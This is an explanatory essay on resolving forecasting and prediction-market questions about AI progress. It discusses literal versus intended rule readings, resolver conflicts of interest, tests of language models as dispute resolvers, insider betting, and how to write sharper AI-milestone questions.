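One objection to following the exact wording is that sometimes nobody relies on it. Polymarket ran a market on the release of Grok 4, a model made by xAI. Its rules required the release to be "publicly announced by Anthropic", a competitor, presumably because somebody had copied them from a market about one of Anthropic's models. Read strictly, the market could hardly resolve yes, whatever xAI did. People who favor literal readings can reply that correcting an obvious slip doesn't require guessing anyone's intention, because the same rules list xAI as the primary source. That reply works for slips, but not for unreasonable rules that the writer intended, such as the requirement in the North Korean missile market for confirmation from the US Department of Defense.

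The argument for following the intention starts from what forecasts are for:

1. People ask for a forecast because they want to know about an event, and the rules are only a way to check whether it happened.
2. No writer can foresee every way in which the rules and the event might come apart.
3. When they do come apart, a literal ruling answers a question that nobody asked and misleads anyone who later uses the forecast.

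The resolver should go by what a reasonable forecaster would have taken the question to mean when it opened. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents* describes this as the current practice of the token holders who settle Polymarket's disputes. For example, if a market asks whether someone ate a sandwich, most people assume that a hot dog doesn't count, even if it meets some technical definition of a sandwich.

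But reasonable people can disagree about what a question meant. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, describe a market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July 2025. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called this a suit, and others said it wasn't one without a tie or a matching set. Neither the question's wording nor its writer's intention settles the dispute, since the writer presumably wanted to know whether Zelensky would wear a suit.

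Resolvers who go by what a question's writer intended can also treat similar cases differently. Polymarket Guide compares a market on a 2025 motor race with one on New York's Democratic mayoral primary. Both markets' rules allowed a consensus of credible reporting as evidence. Voters insisted on the official result for the race but accepted news reports for the primary, even though either result could still have changed.

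The same problem arises when something happens before a deadline but is announced after it, and this matters more for AI. In 2026 traders argued about whether the company Strategy had sold "any Bitcoin by May 31". DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market* quotes the losing trader, who argued that ordinary users took the deadline to apply to the sale, not its disclosure. An AI developer could likewise pass a benchmark threshold on 30 December and report it in January.

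Where money is at stake, following the exact wording seems the better rule, except when it contains an obvious slip, because traders can't know how the resolver will interpret the question's purpose. Someone who studies how predictable AI is also needs to know whether the intended event happened, and can record that as a second outcome. Question writers can reduce the conflict between wording and purpose by including the purpose in the rules and stating whether it overrides a specific clause.

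### What different resolvers know and stand to gain

| Resolver | Expertise | Possible conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|
| The question's author | Knows what the question was meant to ask | May bet on it, or have publicly predicted an answer |
| Platform staff | Know the rules and past rulings | Want to keep traders and avoid embarrassment |
| Expert council | Can judge technical evidence | May work for an AI developer or own its shares |
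| Token holders | Varies, and many are anonymous | May have bet on the market they judge |
| Language models | Read a great deal quickly but can miss or misread sources | May be judging their own developer's products |

A question's author can remove the most obvious conflict of interest by promising not to trade on it. Pfau made this promise for the Manifold Markets question *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?*, proposed a rule change in the comments, and gave traders a week to object. Pfau later wrote about regretting the promise, which suggests that not trading was a real sacrifice.

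Polymarket has no resolver on staff, but it can affect a ruling. After it clarified the rules of a market about a conversation between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, dozens of token holders switched their votes and the market resolved no, in line with the clarification. In another case, it refunded traders because it disagreed with the vote. Refunds seem fair to people who lost on a bad ruling, but they mean the vote isn't always final.

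Expert councils are most useful for questions whose answers nobody can look up. Parallel Forecast recruited volunteer AI researchers to judge counterfactual questions, such as the one about Othello, and to decide whether results on two different benchmarks were comparable. It suggested drawing judges at random for each ruling if the council grew, which would make them harder to lobby. Nobody seems to have measured how accurate such councils are.

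### How token holders settle a dispute

Suppose a Polymarket question asks whether a company will release a new AI model to the public by 30 June, and the company opens it to paying customers in one country. A trader proposes "yes", and someone disputes it because they think one country isn't "the public". If someone also disputes the second proposal, both sides post evidence in UMA's chat channels before the token holders vote, and holders with more tokens at stake have more votes. According to Polymarket, the whole process takes four to six days, and a trader whose proposal is wrong or too early loses the bond.

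The design depends on token holders having a financial interest in honest rulings. The Defiant reports a Wall Street Journal finding that the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes in most disputed markets. Citing the same investigation, Chepkova (2026) reports in *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* that some voters had bet on the markets they were judging. A voter could rationally accept a small loss on UMA tokens to win a large bet, though these bets don't show that anyone voted dishonestly.

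UMA also has a newer version of the system, which lets administrators change the size of the bonds and restrict who makes proposals, according to the security company OpenZeppelin. Restrictions like these would prevent some careless proposals but make the system less open.

The suit market shows how much trading can depend on how the voters will rule. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* puts its volume at $242 million, with over 57% of it (about $138 million) in the last six days, after the market should already have settled. Those traders could learn nothing more about what Zelensky had worn by the deadline, so they were betting on the ruling.

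Disputes are rare, at least as a share of all markets. Wen and colleagues found 558 among 140,582 Polymarket events, or about 0.4%. The largest groups were sports, politics and cryptocurrency. One AI-related case, a market on OpenAI's chief executive, came up again in a later argument about another market. Polymarket Guide's *Polymarket Clarification* recounts that Polymarket clarified the second market's rules while people were trading, and the price of "yes" fell from 90 cents to 55. The trader Domer complained that Polymarket had handled the OpenAI market differently. If a company clarifies some markets and not others, traders also have to predict whether a clarification is coming.

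### Language models as resolvers

Bosse and colleagues also used AI agents to resolve their 1,499 machine-written questions. Three agents ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and a fourth, running on Claude Opus 4.5, broke ties among them. On the 100 questions that a human expert also resolved, the system made four errors: one wrong yes, one wrong no, and two answers to questions it should have annulled. The researchers estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a range of 1.6% to 9.8%.

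That is a good result, given that the expert needed about 13 minutes per question and would have taken some 325 hours to check all 1,499 by hand. But the system annulled only 0.3% of the questions, whereas the expert annulled 3% of the sample.

The agents also had trouble proving that something had not happened. The Gemini agents incorrectly resolved a question about whether the US government would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list, because an obscure addition may never show up in a web search. Agents of this kind also struggle with long PDF files and with pages that load data only after a click. Many benchmark results appear in such files and pages, so the agents may be less accurate on AI questions than they are on average.

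Using several copies of one model helps less than it seems to, because copies with the same instructions are more likely to make the same mistakes. The two Gemini agents with identical instructions disagreed with each other on 70 questions, but each disagreed with the third agent, which had different instructions, on about 100.

Wen and colleagues tested five language models on a harder set of 259 disputed Polymarket questions. The best model, DeepSeek V3.1, matched the final resolution 89.58% of the time, and the worst 71.43%. All five date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better.

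A model that agrees with a bad ruling is also wrong, so agreement doesn't establish accuracy. Some of the 259 questions may never have reached a vote, because a market also settles if nobody disputes the second proposal. Wen and colleagues also don't report how well a resolver would have done by always answering "no". About 71% of Bosse and colleagues' questions resolved no, and if the disputed markets were similar, the worst model did no better than a resolver that always gave that answer.

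The evidence supports using language models to draft rulings that a person checks, particularly when the models disagree or the right answer may be to annul the question. It is too limited to justify letting the models resolve a disputed AI milestone on their own.

### When the developer's staff can bet

Insiders can profit even when the resolver is honest. In December 2025, a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th. Drew reports in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* that four of the accounts together made over $13,000. The profits don't prove that the accounts belonged to OpenAI employees or their friends, since outsiders also guess release dates from rumours.

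Some economists would welcome insider trading because it makes prices more accurate, which helps people who only read the price. But insiders profit at the expense of other traders, who will stop trading if they expect to lose.

Betting by a developer's employees is worse when they can change the outcome. A company can choose when to release a model, which harness's results to report and whether to publish a disappointing score. A bet gives someone involved in those choices a reason to prefer one answer, and the sums can be large. One Polymarket question, on whether a Claude Mythos model would come out by 9 June 2026, drew $1.23 million in trades.

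Platforms can ban developers' employees from trading, but this is hard to enforce when traders are anonymous. Question writers can use an outside test instead of the developer's announcement, and they can close trading before anyone has the results. If trading closes early, though, the forecast won't reflect what people learn in the final weeks.

### The bet on AI images

A bet that the blogger Scott Alexander made in 2022 ran into nearly all of these problems, with only $100 at stake. OpenAI had just released DALL-E 2, which drew attractive pictures but often mixed up who was holding or wearing what. Alexander thought ordinary progress would fix this. A reader called Vitor thought it would require AI to understand the world in a way that such systems didn't. Alexander (2025), in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, gives the terms. On 1 June 2025, they would give the best available image model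 five prompts, which asked for:

1. A woman in a library, in stained glass, and on her shoulder a raven that has a key in its mouth
2. A factory scene in oils, where a man looks at a cat in a top hat
3. A child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell tied to its tail, as digital art
4. An astronaut in space who holds a fox with lipstick on, as a 3D render
5. A farmer with a red basketball inside a cathedral, as pixel art

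The model would draw ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if at least three prompts each produced an image that was "correct in every particular". If he and his opponent disagreed, the writer Gwern would judge.

Three months later Alexander declared victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* (2022), based on images from Google's Imagen. He counted the cat, the llama and the basketball as successes. Imagen did not produce images of people, so he had replaced them with robots. He excused the farmer's appearance because the original bet had not specified a robot farmer.

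Readers objected, and the data-labelling company Surge AI asked ten of its workers to judge the images. Nine accepted the best cat picture. They split five to five on the best llama picture, partly over whether a globe near the llama's rear was a bell on its tail. None thought any of the robots looked like a farmer, and most of the basketballs looked more orange than red. Surge AI concluded that the bet should stay open, and Alexander withdrew his claim.

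By then other people were forecasting the bet on Metaculus. *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) would resolve yes if Edwin Chen, who ran Surge AI, was satisfied that a model had won during 2023. The community forecast was 90%. In January 2024 Chen's team tested newer models and passed only the cat and the farmer, so the question resolved no. According to Chen's *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, DALL-E 3 still couldn't draw bells on tails, foxes wearing lipstick or keys in mouths. The forecasters had overrated the models, expected a more lenient judge, or both.

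On 1 June 2025 a reader of Alexander's blog ran the prompts through ChatGPT 4o, which got all five right on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won and, allowing for the picture's yellow tint, was "willing to call the ball 'red'".

Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, accepted that Alexander had won on the specifics but denied that AI had mastered composition in general. The bet's terms were generous. A model that draws each scene correctly only one time in ten has a 65% chance of passing a given prompt in ten attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and about a 77% chance of passing at least three of the five prompts. Vitor noticed this soon after making the bet but stuck to the terms. The extra attempts didn't affect the result, though, since ChatGPT succeeded on the first.

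Marcus has a stronger point when he questions whether five prompts can show a general ability. The prompts had been public for three years, and ChatGPT still made mistakes when Alexander tried a more complicated one. The bet shows that AI learned to draw scenes like these within three years, though Alexander had first expected such problems to disappear within months. It can't show how complicated a scene has to be before the model fails.

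### What better rules cost

The most basic remedy is for the question to name the harness, computing budget and number of attempts, so forecasters know which of several possible scores they are predicting. But a harness named today may be obsolete in two years, and a question tied to it could resolve "no" even after AI has clearly passed the milestone. A question that specifies a type of harness, such as "the developer's public product with default settings", stays usable for longer but leaves more to the resolver's judgment.

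Writers can also address foreseeable edge cases in the rules. In Polymarket's *Claude Fable 5 restored for US customers by…?*, a labelling error on Anthropic's website doesn't count as restoring the withdrawn model, but a return with restrictions based on customers' nationality can. Clauses like these prevent some disputes, but they take time to write and read. A writer who copies them from one market to the next can also leave in the wrong company's name, for example by requiring Anthropic, rather than xAI, to announce Grok.

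It isn't clear how many disputes better wording would prevent. Wen and colleagues gave four language models the rules and dates of a set of markets, half of which had been disputed, and asked them to pick out the disputed ones. The best model was right 57% of the time, and the researchers concluded that disputes come mainly from events, such as conflicting reports. But GPT-4o was right only 40% of the time, which is too far below half to be chance over 1,098 markets. Reversing all its answers would have made it right 60% of the time, more often than any of the models. So the text contains some information about which markets people will dispute, though that information may reflect the markets' subjects more than the clarity of their rules.

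A fallback source helps when a website disappears or stops publishing. In Polymarket's *Claude Mythos* market on a coding leaderboard, if the site is down when the resolver checks, the market uses the first score to appear afterwards. If the site stays down for a week, the market resolves no. This gives a definite answer, but people who were right about the model can lose. Polymarket's earthquake market had a better last resort. It allowed another credible source if the official list still hadn't caught up after a week. However, two sources may measure different things, as two harnesses do.

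Some questions offer several routes to yes. Parallel Forecast's database of 76 AI questions includes one on whether a neural model would reach 70% on a high-school mathematics exam by 2021. It would resolve yes in any of three cases:

- A credible report shows a model scoring at least 70% on a set of problems from a 2019 DeepMind paper.
- An expert council judges it 95% likely that a competent laboratory could build such a model if it tried.
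- A model achieves something on another benchmark that the council is 95% confident is equally impressive.

Progress would then count even if nobody ran that particular test. But every route adds another way to get a wrong yes. If each of the three independently has a 3% chance of producing one, the chance that at least one does is about 9% (1 − 0.97³). The 95% requirement keeps that risk low, but it also means a council that is 90% sure the milestone was reached has to leave the question unresolved or answer no.

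Resolving a question to a judge's probability avoids this sudden jump in payout. If the judge's confidence rises from 49% to 51%, a "yes" token goes from nothing to $1 under a yes/no ruling, but only from 49 cents to 51 cents under this rule. Traders therefore have much less to gain by lobbying the judge over a close case. Christiano adopted the rule for cases where Olympiad grading was seriously in doubt. Pfau's Manifold question used it as a fallback. If no good test appeared by the end of 2025, the question would resolve to Pfau's own probability that one engineer, given four months, could have made an existing AI system beat the Metaculus community. The drawback is that forecasters have to predict Pfau's opinion, and nobody can check a probability against the facts.

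A group of related questions depends less on any single judge or test. For example, a writer could ask about a coding benchmark, the share of AI-written changes that maintainers accept, and programmers' wages. If all three move together, an odd result on one matters less. But each question needs its own rules and will attract fewer forecasters, and someone still has to decide what a mixed result means.

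The most convincing remedy is for an independent tester to write new tasks, keep them secret until the deadline, and run the systems itself. Fresh prompts of similar difficulty, for instance, would have removed any suspicion that developers had trained their models on Alexander's five prompts. This remedy is also the most expensive, and the tester can use each set of tasks only once if they pass through the developer's computers. The tester also can't examine a model that the developer won't share.

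### Rewriting a weak question

"Will AI match expert programmers by 2028?" looks like a question that forecasters could answer, but two of them could agree on everything about AI and still give very different probabilities. One possible rewrite replaces each part:

| Original | What is unclear | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| "AI" | Whether unreleased systems count, and how much computing and help they may use | One coding agent that any business could buy by 31 December 2028, with default settings, no human help and up to $500 of computing per task |
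| "expert programmers" | Anyone from a competent professional to the best in the world | People with at least ten years of paid experience who are new to the project |
| No tasks named | Programming includes everything from small repairs to designing whole systems | 200 requests that users or staff made to working software projects in January 2029, each taking an expert about a day |
| "match" | Quality, speed or cost | With one attempt per task, the agent's acceptance rate is no more than five percentage points below the experts'. Reviewers don't know who did the work |
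| "by 2028" | The beginning or the end of the year | On sale by 31 December 2028, with a test report by 30 June 2029 |
| No resolver named | Who decides, and what happens without a test | A tester named when the question opens, with no funding from AI developers. Without a report, the question resolves to the median probability that five named experts give to the agent passing |

The tester's staff, the reviewers and the five experts may not trade on the question. The tasks come from January 2029, so no version of the agent on sale in December could have trained on them, but the tester has to make sure that the developer hasn't updated the agent since then.

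The five-point margin allows for luck. Suppose that, in the long run, reviewers would accept 70% of both the experts' work and the agent's. If the rule required the agent to score at least as high as the experts, an equally good agent would fail about half the time. With the margin, it passes about 87% of the time. An agent whose true rate is only 60% passes about 16% of the time. If the tester tried three such agents and counted the best, the chance of a wrong yes could rise to about 40%, so the tester has to name one agent before opening the tasks, though it might pick the wrong one.

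This costs much more than reading a leaderboard. At $150 an hour, 200 eight-hour tasks cost $240,000. If three reviewers each take an hour on each of the 400 pieces of work, that adds $180,000, and the agent's computing could add $100,000. A platform can't spend half a million dollars on every question, but it might find a sponsor for one that thousands of people use.

The word "acceptance" is the main remaining ambiguity. A reviewer from a start-up may accept code that works today, while one from a bank may reject the same code because it will be hard to maintain. Written instructions and a majority vote would reduce such disagreements, but whoever writes the instructions will still partly decide what counts as matching an expert.
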